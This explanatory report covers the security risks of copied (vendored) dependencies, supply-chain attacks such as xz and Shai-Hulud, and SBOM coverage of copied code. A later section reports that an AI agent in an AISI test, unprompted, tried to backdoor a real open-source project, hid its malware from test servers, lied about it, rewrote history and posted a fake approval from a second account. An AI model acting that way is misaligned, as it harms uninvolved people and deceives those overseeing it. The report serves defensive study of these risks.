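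Reid and colleagues confirmed the libpng flaw by hand in 82 independent projects with recent activity. Dependabot hadn't flagged it in any of those on GitHub, although it had raised other alerts in several. The researchers sent each project a patch. Within two weeks, seven maintainers had accepted it and one had upgraded libpng. Two said they would keep the vulnerable code, and the other 72 didn't reply. The result suggests that maintainers often leave a flaw in place even when someone reports it and supplies the fix, though two weeks is a short time for volunteers.

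The same researchers examined ten of the libpng copies with unknown changes and found that eight no longer had the flaw. This hints that the repair rate for vendored code may be closer to 83% than to 44%, though ten projects are too few to be sure.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023), in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, give a much bleaker figure. Starting from 3,615 vulnerable files, they found more than three million orphan vulnerabilities in over 700,000 projects, and only 1.3% ever received a fix. It is hard to reconcile this with even the lower figure from He and colleagues. They started from different sets of flaws and counted different things: Reid, Rahkema and Walden counted vulnerabilities across projects, while He and colleagues counted copying commits after removing many duplicates. Abandoned projects probably weigh more heavily in the first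 count. I'd trust neither

 figure as an estimate for software that people actually use.

Active maintainers miss fixes too. In *PaReco*, Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues studied 182 pairs of projects, each an original and a long-lived fork that had both been updated recently, to see whether bug fixes in one had reached the other. They found 1,116 fixes that were present in both and 1,008 that one side had missed. The missed fixes were on average 52 weeks old. A paper by He and colleagues cites a median of 27 weeks from the same work, so a minority of very old fixes probably pulls the average up. Most of these were not necessarily security fixes, and one example only removes a compiler warning. Still, these maintainers knew where their code had come from, and they missed almost half of the fixes in those two groups.

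### Two copies, followed by hand

The Point Cloud Library's copy of zlib is the most extreme case of a delayed fix. The flaw, CVE-2016-9840, was found during a security audit of zlib. As a small optimization, a function moved a pointer to before the start of an array, which C doesn't allow. The zlib developers removed the optimization. CERT.dk's *CVE-2016-9840 (GCVE-0-2016-9840)* (2017) links to a public discussion of the flaw from December 2016.

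More than eight years later, on 2 March 2025, a contributor called tabudz offered the same change to the Point Cloud Library in a pull request, *Fix: Potential Vulnerability in Cloned zlib-Function* (2025). A maintainer accepted it the next day, so the fix took almost no time once somebody had noticed it was needed.

The copy's own CVE number followed in May but has been of limited use to scanners. GCVE's *GHSA-hg9g-m8wg-jv2x* (2025), a record of GitHub's advisory, lists no affected package, so scanners have nothing to match. In July 2026, Ubuntu's page on CVE-2025-4638 still marked its Point Cloud Library package as "Needs evaluation".

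The danger was probably smaller than the delay suggests. A Singaporean government agency assigned the critical rating, and the US National Vulnerability Database hasn't added its own, according to the database's *CVE-2025-4638 Detail*. Upstream describes the fix only as avoiding the possibility of undefined behaviour. Recent versions of the Point Cloud Library also don't use the copy by default.

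GDAL, a library for reading maps and satellite images, is a better-run project that contains a copy of LibTIFF. In one case its developers copied in a security fix three days after upstream published it. The fix then took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 repositories that depend on GDAL, according to He and colleagues, because it had to wait for a GDAL release. A declared package would have led to a proposed update on the first day, as they argue, but many teams would not have opened the proposal.

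Keeping the copy current takes judgement as well as time. An old ticket from OSGeo, the foundation behind GDAL, records a partial upgrade of LibTIFF. The developers left out only some changes to one file, which were unrelated to security and altered GDAL's output. The decision was reasonable, and the ticket includes an explanation. But the resulting folder doesn't match any single LibTIFF release.

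Some advisories do mention GDAL's copy. The description in Debian's *CVE-2019-17546* says the flaw affects LibTIFF "as used in GDAL through 3.0.1 and other products". That helps GDAL's users, but users of the "other products" have to find out for themselves whether they are affected.

A more recent flaw shows the delay inside a single organisation. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9900* (2025), an attacker can make LibTIFF write chosen data to almost any place in memory by putting an abnormally large height in a TIFF image's metadata. Ubuntu fixed its separate LibTIFF package on 29 September 2025 (Ubuntu, *USN-7783-1*, 2025). The fix covered releases including the old 14.04 and 16.04 (LWN, *Ubuntu alert USN-7783-1 (tiff)*, 2025).

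Those two versions also had a GDAL package with its own copy of LibTIFF. Ubuntu's *USN-8345-1* (2026) announced a fix for that copy on 28 May 2026, eight months after the LibTIFF update in September, and OSV's *USN-8345-1* (2026) confirms it was the same flaw. Somebody who had installed the September update could reasonably have believed the problem was gone. The notice covers only these two old releases, so it doesn't show a similar delay for people on newer ones.

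### What faster bug-finding would change

AI tools that search code for vulnerabilities could increase the danger from copies that receive fixes slowly, even if upstream projects promptly fix every flaw the tools find. The size of this effect is uncertain because none of the studies above separates flaws found by AI tools from other flaws, but simple arithmetic shows how it would work.

Suppose upstream publishes four security fixes a year and a team takes two years to apply each one to its copy. At any time, the copy has about eight publicly known flaws. If AI tools double the number of fixes and the team still takes two years to apply each one, the copy will eventually have about sixteen. Each fix also reveals a flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the file.

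AI may also help attackers turn a published fix into a working attack sooner, which matters most for teams that update quickly. If attackers need 30 days, a team that updates within 14 is safe. If they need only one day, the same team is exposed for up to 13 days. A copy that waits 640 days would be exposed for 639 days instead of 610, an increase of about 5%. For slow copies like this, the number of new fixes matters more than the speed of attackers. Faster attacks would have a larger effect on a project like GDAL, which can copy a fix in three days but needs two months to deliver it.

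## When does a local copy protect against a supply-chain attack, and when does it hide one?

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from somebody else. A local copy can protect against one because it doesn't change when upstream does, which is also why it misses security fixes. If an attacker takes over packlet and publishes a malicious version 1.4.4, the photo-sharing team's copy of 1.4.2 stays as it was.

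A local copy protects the team only until somebody updates it. If the update happens while the malicious release, version 1.4.4, is available, the bad code enters the team's repository. The registry may withdraw the release an hour later, but the code stays in the copy, and the team may never receive an alert.

### The case for keeping a copy

In his essay *Vendoring*, Carson Gross, the creator of the JavaScript web page library htmx, argues for copying dependencies into a project. In about a minute, a developer can download one file from an address that includes the version, save it in a vendor folder under a name such as "htmx-2.0.4.min.js", and commit it. The copy isn't opaque, because a reviewer can see from the file name which release to compare it with.

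Gross values copies partly because a build then needs only the repository. In 2016 a developer withdrew the npm package left-pad, and builds failed at companies including Facebook, PayPal and Netflix. A project with its own copy would still have built. Developers can also read a copied library, step through it in a debugger and change it if they have to. Being able to change it seems to matter most in practice, given how often developers vendor code to bypass upstream.

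Gross also worries about transitive dependencies, which are packages that nobody on a project chose but that its other packages need. The htmx library needs no other packages to run, and its manifest lists little more than a dozen for development. But once npm had added everything those packages needed, the lockfile contained 411 packages, which took up 110 MB. Gross found that one of them adds a recent JavaScript feature to older browsers. He didn't want it, because it could have let him write code that would break in the old browsers htmx supported.

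Vendoring handles chains of dependencies poorly, because whoever copies a library also has to copy everything it depends on. Gross calls this a "massive drawback" but thinks it is partly useful, since developers will add fewer dependencies if adding them is hard. He mentions DaisyUI, a web design library that went from 100 dependencies in its third version to none in its fifth.

Vendoring suits a library like htmx, which is a single file with no dependencies. For larger libraries the security benefit is less certain. Gross argues that a security team can analyse copied code, so it isn't opaque, but few teams will read 110 MB of other people's code. Even his sample command downloads the minified version of htmx, although he recommends the readable one.

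### Why Linux distributions object

A Linux distribution, such as Debian or Ubuntu, packages thousands of programs and sends out security updates for them. If forty programs share one installed copy of packlet, the distribution can fix them all by replacing one package. If each program has its own copy, somebody has to find and fix all forty copies and rebuild every program. For example, Ubuntu fixed a flaw in LibTIFF eight months before it fixed GDAL's copy.

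Mageia, a smaller distribution, discourages vendored libraries for this reason. It also discourages static linking, and it forbids builds that download their own dependencies, because packagers may not be able to tell afterwards which versions went into the program. Licences such as the GPL also require distributors to supply source code, so packagers have to keep a copy of whatever the build downloaded.

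These rules take a lot of work to follow. To add one complicated application, a packager may first have to package dozens or hundreds of dependencies separately. According to Mageia's wiki, this doesn't scale, and some new applications aren't available to the distribution's users. Go and Rust programs are particularly difficult to package.

The wiki therefore proposes letting packagers bundle dependencies if they list the names and versions. A scanner would regularly check these lists and open a bug report when a program needed rebuilding. If a bundled dependency needed a local patch instead of an upgrade, packagers might have to package it separately first, so that nobody had to maintain the same patch in many places. The proposal keeps the restrictions on C and C++ programs, because they tend to have fewer small dependencies.

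Fedora, a larger distribution, has allowed bundling since 2015 as long as packages declare it. A declaration can still be too incomplete or outdated to use. Some of Mageia's Go packages may already list the libraries they bundle, but the lists have no version numbers and nothing keeps them up to date with the code.

Gross and the distributions disagree less than their slogans suggest. Neither defends a copy whose version nobody knows. Gross is writing for developers who maintain a few copies in one project, while a distribution has to fix a flaw in every program it ships.

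### Lockfiles and waiting periods

A team can also avoid a bad release without copying anything. If the photo site's lockfile lists packlet 1.4.2, an ordinary installation will fetch 1.4.2 even after 1.4.4 comes out.

A lockfile protects only the project that contains it. When npm installs a published package, it ignores any package-lock.json inside and chooses from the versions that the package's manifest allows at that time. Users of a command-line tool published by a careful team can therefore get a malicious dependency that the team never downloaded.

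Lockfiles have to change from time to time, and a waiting period makes those changes safer. A team can set its package manager to ignore any release less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that someone will discover a malicious release and the registry will remove it within that time. pnpm, an alternative to npm, added a setting for this in September 2025, and Yarn and Dependabot have one too.

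Attacks could still be discovered if everybody waited before installing new npm releases, because security companies scan those releases automatically and have no reason to wait.

Waiting also delays security fixes. A week is short compared with the median of 640 days that He and colleagues found for changes to vulnerable copies, but it is too long if attackers are already using the flaw. Dependabot's waiting period therefore doesn't apply to security updates. Teams that set up their own exception should require a published advisory, not just a publisher's statement that a release is urgent, because an attacker who controls a package can also write its release notes.

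A declared package with a lockfile and a waiting period gets most of the protection that a copy gives against bad releases, and tools can still match it to security advisories. The copy is still better if the registry is unreachable or the team needs to change the code. Neither helps much if an attacker stays undetected for months and the team updates during that time.

### Poisoned releases

In September 2025, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages. npm lets a package run a script during installation, and the worm used this to search the computer for passwords and access tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, it added itself to the owner's other packages and published new versions. One of the first infected packages was @ctrl/tinycolor, a colour library with about two million downloads a week. A second outbreak in November infected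 roughly 700 packages, including some from Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

The worm would not have touched a copy of tinycolor that a team had made in August. If a developer refreshed the copy during the attack, the effect would have depended on how they did it. Running "npm install" and then copying the files would have run the worm on the developer's computer before any colleague saw a diff. A developer who only downloaded and unpacked the package archive would not have run the worm, but would have committed it to the repository. A reviewer might well have noticed it, since a colour library doesn't normally gain a minified file of several megabytes, but GitHub might have collapsed that file or left it out of the diff.

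Comparing the package with its public source would also have exposed the worm, which used stolen tokens to publish straight to npm without changing the source repository.

Comparing the package with its repository would not have exposed the Shai-Hulud worm when it returned in October 2026 in tensorlake, a package that developers use to connect to a cloud service. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), somebody pushed the malicious files to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name on 7 October. A day later, the project's own release workflow published them in version 0.5.144, so the package and the repository would have matched. An auditor would have learned more by comparing the new release with the previous one and asking why the package now launched an unreadable file during installation.

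A signed record of how a package was built can have the same weakness. Socket, a security company, found that the worm creates such records through Sigstore, a widely used signing system, before republishing a victim's packages. The record can accurately identify the workflow that built a package, but it gives little assurance that the package is safe if the attacker controls that workflow.

Vendoring every library doesn't keep this worm out of a repository either. StepSecurity, another security company, reported that the worm writes settings files into any repository it can reach. It then runs again when somebody opens the project in the code editor VS Code or in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One developer who installed tensorlake for a different project could therefore infect the photo site's repository. The worm also steals GitHub tokens, which might let an attacker edit the vendored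 files directly.

The attack on bee-js, a JavaScript library for the Swarm storage network, was much shorter. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that the malicious version 13.3.0 was the latest on npm for about 75 minutes on 9 November. Its code ran during installation, whether or not the project used the library. Projects with an existing copy or a lockfile that pinned 13.2.0 were safe. But two of the Swarm project's own tools accepted a version range that included 13.3.0, so a fresh installation of either could have fetched it.

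By Socket's rough estimate, bee-js 13.3.0 had only about ten downloads, including some by security scanners. This is a point in favour of waiting periods, as it suggests that a malicious release can be discovered without many people installing it first.

The cleanup advice shows how copies can prolong an attack. Users had to pin version 13.2.0 and clear any cached copies of 13.3.0, including those on npm mirrors. A mirror is a server that stores packages, often so that a company doesn't have to rely on the public registry. A mirror that fetched bee-js during those 75 minutes could keep supplying the malicious version after npm had stopped. A vendored copy from the same period would be harder to find, especially if nobody had recorded its version.

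The attackers also released a malicious version of Swarm Desktop, an application that uses bee-js. Its maintainers replaced that release with version 0.56.3, which they said had the same code as the last good version. The Hacker News compared the source code of those two versions and found changes only in the version number and release notes. Outsiders could check the maintainers' statement because both versions had a number and public source code, which an opaque copy lacks.

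### Releases that differed from the code people reviewed

Dominic Tarr, who wrote the npm package event-stream, no longer used it in 2018 and gave control to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. On 9 September the volunteer released version 3.3.6 with a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was then harmless. A week later they released 4.0.0 without it, so people who looked at event-stream's latest code saw nothing unusual. A malicious flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appeared on 5 October, and new installations of event-stream 3.3.6 included it automatically.

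The malicious code was in flatmap-stream's minified file but not in the readable source on GitHub. It decrypted more code that the attacker had hidden in a test data file, and it did its damage only in the build of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. Other users saw at most a warning about an outdated decryption function. Some developers traced the warning to flatmap-stream, one of them reported the problem on 20 November, and npm removed the package six days later.

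An auditor could have found the extra code by minifying flatmap-stream's readable source and comparing the result with the published file. Checking only event-stream would have missed it, because event-stream itself contained nothing malicious. A team that had copied both packages in September would have been safe unless it refreshed its copies in October, in which case it would have committed the malicious code in a form that reviewers can hardly read.

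The attack on xz, a compression tool in most Linux distributions, took much longer to prepare. A person using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. They released version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March, both with a back door. On some systems, the back door affected the program that handles remote logins.

Most of the malicious code was in xz's public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but nothing in the repository would run it. Jia Tan included the build script that extracted it only in the release archives, the packaged source code that distributions usually download. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test system took about half a second longer than usual and used too much processor time. He published his findings on 29 March.

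Comparing the release archive with the repository would have shown the altered script. But release archives for projects like xz routinely contain thousands of lines of generated build scripts that aren't in Git, so an extra script alone was not suspicious. An auditor would have had to regenerate the scripts and check what still differed.

Vendoring would have protected some projects by accident. A project that copied only the library's C files and compiled them with its own build rules would never have run Jia Tan's script. The script also checked whether the build was for a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package, so the distributions were the target. Most of their users escaped because stable releases take many months to adopt new versions and still had an older xz.

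In the third case, upstream was clean and only a copy was bad. Cursor makes an AI code editor whose users can install extensions from a marketplace. The marketplace takes its extensions from a public registry, Open VSX, and serves copies of them from a cache. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker found credentials in stored records of coding-agent sessions and used them to get into more of the company's tools. On 29 October 2026, the attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into the cache. Open VSX never had the malicious version.

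Cursor's *Security notice* says that the altered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. The malicious code was in the extension's main file. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) reports that a co-founder of OpenSourceMalware, whose researchers analysed the package, described 66 malicious lines in front of the legitimate code. Those lines tried to give the attacker remote access, but on most Windows and Mac computers the extension lacked the permissions to complete the attack.

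Researchers disclosed the attack as a compromise of Anthropic's official extension, and it was traced to Cursor's cache only afterward. Comparing hashes would have shown immediately, without anyone reading code, whether the cached file matched the one on Open VSX. If the two files have the same version number but different hashes, one of them is wrong.

The version number alone was a poor guide to whether a copy was safe. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and its update two weeks later added 2.1.312. Someone with an altered 2.1.312 who read only the first notice would have thought they were unaffected.

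The following table applies two tests to all six attacks.

| Attack | Time available | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? | Comparison that would have shown the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud (2025) | Hours to days | In most cases | Package with its public source |
| tensorlake (2026) | About a day at most | Yes | New release with the previous one |
| bee-js (2026) | 75 minutes | Yes | New release with the previous one |
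| event-stream (2018) | 52 days | No | flatmap-stream's minified file with its readable source |
| xz (2024) | 34 days | No | Release archive with the Git repository |
| Claude Code extension (2026) | 11 hours | Not reliably | Cached file with the one on Open VSX |

A waiting period might not protect the Claude Code extension. The wait is normally counted from a version's release date, so an attacker who can replace stored files can choose a version that is already old enough to pass.

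Comparing a vendored copy with its original release exposed the extra line in packlet, but of the six attacks, it would have caught only the Cursor attack. In the other five, the release itself was malicious, so a faithful copy would have passed. A team updating a vendored library should therefore also compare the new release with the previous one and with the public source. This takes longer, but the team only has to do it when it updates the library.

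### When a coding agent chooses the package

A coding agent can install malicious code even if nobody has tampered with an existing package. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli startup studied llms.txt files, which companies put on their websites so that AI models can read their documentation. The researchers scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, or about 2%, a file pointed to a package or web domain that nobody had registered.

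The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when a computer ran them. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes from Nous Research. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake, but it shows that some large companies let them install a package without anyone checking who owns it.

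Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that "agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them," and that the people supervising the agents don't question the docs either. A person working alone could make the same mistake by pasting a command from a trusted website.

Comparing the copy with upstream doesn't help here, because the attacker publishes the upstream package. A lockfile doesn't protect the first installation, because the agent adds the new package to it and the recorded hash then pins the attacker's code. A waiting period would stop a package that is only a few hours old, but an attacker could register the name, publish something harmless and wait.

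A better control is to have a person approve every package name that is new to the manifest. Checking who publishes a package and how long it has existed takes far less time than reading its code. But if the agent copies the package's files into a vendor folder, no new name appears in the manifest, and the reviewer has to notice the package in the diff.

### When a coding agent submits the malicious code

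The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how an AI model tried to carry out a supply-chain attack in July 2026 that nobody had asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could break into simulated company networks. It had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

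An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. A matching keyword and a matching email domain led it to two real developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent planned to put malicious code into software that one of them maintained, wrongly assuming that an automatic update would carry the code into the simulated network. It spent 34 hours trying to get the code accepted.

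The agent's pull request contained a working bug fix and a hidden malware installer. The installer was designed not to run on the project's automated test servers, so passing the tests was no evidence that the change was safe. A bystander read the diff and warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this and replaced the malicious code, which went through three versions in all. It also rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence and used a second account to post that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the pull request, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

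If the maintainer had accepted the change, the malicious code would have become part of upstream. An existing vendored copy would have been safe until its next update. It would then have matched upstream exactly, as with tensorlake. Anyone who later downloaded the project's installers would also have been exposed.

The attempt shows that whoever controls a branch can rewrite its history, so a reviewer should read the code again after any such change. An approving comment from an unknown account is very weak evidence that code is safe. The bystander caught the code in a pull request small enough to read, but the same lines in the 40,000-line packlet update might not even have appeared on the page.

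AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't measure how often agents attack real projects. Most of the actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent, and the public versions of both models have their filters on. Still, Alspach (2026) points out in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive people.

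AISI (2026) has since tightened the security of its tests and investigated why the model behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports simulations that recreated the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

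These results are a reason not to accept an agent's explanation of a change as part of the review. A maintainer who asks whether a harmful update is safe may get a correct answer from an agent that would still submit the update.

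## Do software bills of materials list copied code?

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, usually leaves out copied code unless somebody adds it by hand. Teams normally create SBOMs with programs called generators. The common ones find most components by reading manifests and lockfiles, which don't list unrecorded copies. Recipients are often customers, who can't check the repository for missing components.

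### How a generator makes the list

The two main SBOM formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. In both, an SBOM is a structured file with an entry for each component. An entry for packlet would give its name, its version and an identifier, typically a package URL such as "pkg:npm/packlet@1.4.2", which combines the registry, the package name and the version.

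When an advisory comes out, a tool can search a company's stored SBOMs for the package and check whether the listed version is affected. This is quicker than examining every product again, and it works for products whose source code the company has never seen. But the package's name in the SBOM has to match its name in the advisory, and *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) found that different SBOM generators wrote the name of the same Java package in three ways.

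An SBOM generator can run at several points in a program's life. The US and German cybersecurity agencies distinguish six types of SBOM, one of which lists only components that developers plan to use. The table shows what a generator for each of the other five types would find if the team had compiled its copy of packlet into the site's own program.

| Type of SBOM | What the generator examines | What it would find of the copy |
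|---|---|---|
| Source | Files in the repository | Three source files with no manifest entry |
| Build | The build process | A compiler processing those files along with the site's own |
| Analysed | The finished program or package | Machine code merged into the site's program |
| Deployed | The system where the program is installed | The same merged program |
| Runtime | The program while it runs | No separate packlet library |

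Working at a later stage therefore doesn't solve the problem. At every stage, the generator would have to recognise packlet's code without a label.

Lockfiles are much easier to use because they have a standard structure. Reichmann and colleagues also read the source code of five generators and found that only one, cdxgen, could scan a project's program code for dependencies, and only if the user turns this on. For C programs, cdxgen then looks for the header files the code includes and tries to match them with libraries installed on the computer. This probably wouldn't identify a library that exists only in the project's own folder.

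Some generators can also install a project's packages or run its build scripts to get a more complete list. If the project is malicious, the generator may run the attacker's code on the build server. Cdxgen, one such generator, received a CVE number in 2024 after a user reported this risk.

### What five generators found

To test SBOM generators, Reichmann and colleagues defined a component as any part of a product that comes from outside the project and either ships as executable code or runs with the product, so that it could introduce a vulnerability. This includes copied code, whether or not a manifest lists it, but excludes remote services, because none of their code enters the product.

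They then sorted the ways in which a component can enter a program:

- Developers can copy source code or declare a package.
- Build tools can merge a library into the program through static linking.
- A running program can use a library already on the computer, load a plugin, or call a library written in another language.

The researchers use "vendoring" more narrowly than most programmers do. They call a library vendored only if it is complete and unmodified, and still has the information that identifies its origin. They would call a copy of packlet with one altered line "code reuse".

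To test the generators, they wrote two small packages that do little except print their own names and versions. They added these packages to test projects in different ways, then built and ran each project to see which versions it used, so that they had a correct answer to compare with each SBOM. They wrote 45 tests in Python, Java, Go, PHP, Rust and C, and ran each one with cdxgen, Syft, Trivy, ORT and Microsoft's sbom-tool, making 225 runs in total.

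| How the code entered the project | What the generators found |
|---|---|
| A copied source file | Nothing, in any of the six languages |
| An undeclared package in the language's vendor folder | All five found it in Go, and none in PHP |
| A package manager | Most tests passed, often with extra entries |
| Static linking | Only cdxgen and Syft found it, and only in Java |
| A plugin loaded by the running program | All five found it in Go; only cdxgen and Syft did in Java |
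| The standard C library, called from another language | Nothing |

In the simplest test, the researchers copied a source file from one of their packages into the project's own files, as a developer might do with packlet. No generator listed the copied file.

The vendor-folder test used a package placed in the folder where the language normally keeps vendored code, with no manifest entry. Only Go and PHP had a suitable folder. The tools cdxgen, Syft and Trivy missed the PHP package. ORT stopped with an error because it expected a lockfile, and sbom-tool doesn't support PHP.

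The generators probably succeeded in Go by relying on module files, not by recognising the vendored code itself. Go can't compile a project without those files, and the researchers acknowledge that this arguably turns their Go tests into tests of declared packages. The copied-file test showed that module files don't help when a developer copies a single Go file into the project's own folder.

Tests like these are good evidence that a generator consistently misses some kinds of component, because the researchers know exactly what it should have found. The tests can't show how many components are missing from real SBOMs, because that depends on how often and in what ways developers copy code. The researchers also used each generator's default settings and one package manager per language, so a team that turned on more options might get a longer list. But they gave the generators lockfiles,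 which real projects sometimes leave out, so the results for declared packages were probably better than usual.

The invented packages may also be a poor test of some tools that the researchers didn't include. A tool that recognises well-known libraries by their contents could find a copy of zlib but miss a package invented for the test.

### Does copied code count as a component?

Developers of an SBOM generator could reasonably reply that the list was never meant to include copied code. Official definitions of a component differ, and Reichmann and colleagues argue that this leaves each developer to choose what counts as one.

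The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first widely used list of minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM) in 2021. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, replaced it with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which it wrote with 17 other organisations, including its German counterpart, the BSI. The European Union has its own definition of an SBOM in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces that definition.

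The last column below applies each definition to packlet's source files after the team has copied and compiled them into its own program. Only CISA's definition mentions copying, so the other entries in that column are interpretations.

| Source | What counts as a component | Does the copy count? |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA | "Units of software defined by suppliers or authors" | Only if somebody defines the copy as a unit |
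| BSI | "A single executable file or an archive file" | Probably not, because the copy has no such file of its own |
| Cyber Resilience Act | "Software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system" | Probably, because packlet's authors meant other programs to include it |
| CISA and partners | Independent, trackable units, with copied code treated as a dependency | Yes |

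Under the BSI's definition, packlet would count if the team shipped it as a separate library file, but the same code would not count once a compiler had merged it into the site's program. A pasted function is even harder to classify. It might qualify under the Act if it came from a published library, but this is less clear if it came from a programming forum.

CISA addresses copied code directly, but only in a footnote. It expects developers who reuse another project to make a named internal copy and import that copy into their program. If they paste code instead, CISA considers the code "effectively a dependency" and says that an SBOM's author may list it as if it were a named local fork, but doesn't require this. This is still the clearest official support for listing copied code, and the BSI co-authored the document.

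CISA says that an SBOM should cover all of a product's components, including the dependencies of its dependencies. The 2021 version asked only for top-level dependencies. CISA also tells SBOM authors to state explicitly when they don't know something, such as a component's version or who produced it. A team with an opaque copy can therefore list it as "packlet, version unknown" instead of guessing or leaving it out.

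The new hash field is poorly suited to copied code, because CISA asks for a hash of each component's executable file, and a library compiled into a larger program has no executable file of its own. The identifier field is more useful because it can hold a commit hash or a Software Hash Identifier. For a single file, a Software Hash Identifier uses the same calculation as Git's blob hash, so it could identify an unaltered copy even if nobody knew the version.

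### What the rules require in December 2026

CISA published a draft of its revised list in August 2025 and the final version on 29 July 2026. It added ten elements, including each component's licence and the stage at which the SBOM was generated. The document creates no new legal requirements, but customers can write its terms into contracts, and CISA encourages organisations to request SBOMs that meet them.

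The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), is in force, but its duties begin in stages. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and security incidents within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also gives December 2027 as the date the Act becomes fully applicable. Manufacturers therefore have about a year before they must have an SBOM.

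The guide *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* quotes the relevant annex, which requires only a list in a common machine-readable format that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". Manufacturers don't have to publish the list, so customers may never see it, though authorities can ask for it if they give a reason.

If the photo site's code calls packlet directly, packlet is a top-level dependency in the ordinary sense. The definition of a component neither expressly includes copied code nor exempts it, so a manufacturer that lists only what is in its lockfile is taking a legal risk. A department of the European Commission contributed to CISA's document, but the document states that it does not interpret EU law, so its footnote can't settle whether the definition covers copied code.

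Two newer documents may help manufacturers. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission adopted guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, after a public consultation. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to consult it. On 22 October, ENISA published practical advice on SBOMs, mainly for smaller companies.

Even before 2027, the reporting duty gives manufacturers a reason to record the code they have copied. If attackers start exploiting a flaw in packlet, a company that doesn't know it ships packlet is unlikely to realise it has something to report.

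### Writing an entry by hand

Suppose the photo-sharing team applies only the security fix from packlet 1.4.3 to its copy of version 1.4.2. Listing the copy as 1.4.2 would suggest that it still had the flaw, but listing it as 1.4.3 would be false because the rest of the code is still from 1.4.2.

CycloneDX has a set of fields called "pedigree" for this situation. A shortened entry, with an invented commit and a placeholder CVE number, might look like this:

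```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "packlet",
  "version": "1.4.2-photosite.1",
  "purl": "pkg:generic/photosite/packlet@1.4.2-photosite.1",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      {
        "type": "library",
        "name": "packlet",
        "version": "1.4.2",
        "purl": "pkg:npm/packlet@1.4.2"
      }
    ],
    "commits": [
      { "uid": "3f9d1c7e5b2a4860d1e7c9b35a8f02647be1d9c4" }
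    ],
    "patches": [
      {
        "type": "backport",
        "diff": { "url": "vendor/patches/length-check.patch" },
        "resolves": [
          { "type": "security", "id": "CVE-2026-XXXXX" }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The first few lines describe the team's own version, with a suffix to distinguish it from upstream's. The "ancestors" field gives the release that the team copied. The "commits" field identifies the upstream commit that contains the fix, and "patches" points to a file with the exact changes. The patch is a "backport" because it brings code from a newer version to an older one. A complete entry would also include the licence and the other details that CISA asks for.

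SPDX records the same facts as relationships between separate entries. In SPDX 2.3, the main lines would be:

```text
PackageName: packlet
SPDXID: SPDXRef-packlet-local
PackageVersion: 1.4.2-photosite.1
PackageSourceInfo: <text>Includes upstream commit 3f9d1c7e</text>
Relationship: SPDXRef-packlet-local DESCENDANT_OF SPDXRef-packlet-1.4.2
Relationship: SPDXRef-length-check PATCH_APPLIED SPDXRef-packlet-local
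```

The upstream release and the patch file each need their own entry. The commit goes into a free-text field here, so software can't use it as easily as in CycloneDX.

With either record, a scanner that checks only a component's main identifier will search for the photo site's private version of packlet and find no advisories. It would have to follow the link to the ancestor to find any new vulnerability affecting packlet 1.4.2. If the team used upstream's identifier for the main entry instead, scanners would find every relevant advisory, but they would also report the flaw the team has already fixed.

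The team can respond to that false alarm with a VEX document, a machine-readable statement of whether a vulnerability affects a particular product. Using upstream's identifier is probably safer for most teams, since someone will check the copy after a false alarm but not after a missed advisory.

The person who writes a pedigree record can also get it wrong. Neither format checks that the files in "vendor/packlet" match the description, so a reviewer still has to compare the files with the patched upstream release.

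### Lists that travel with a package

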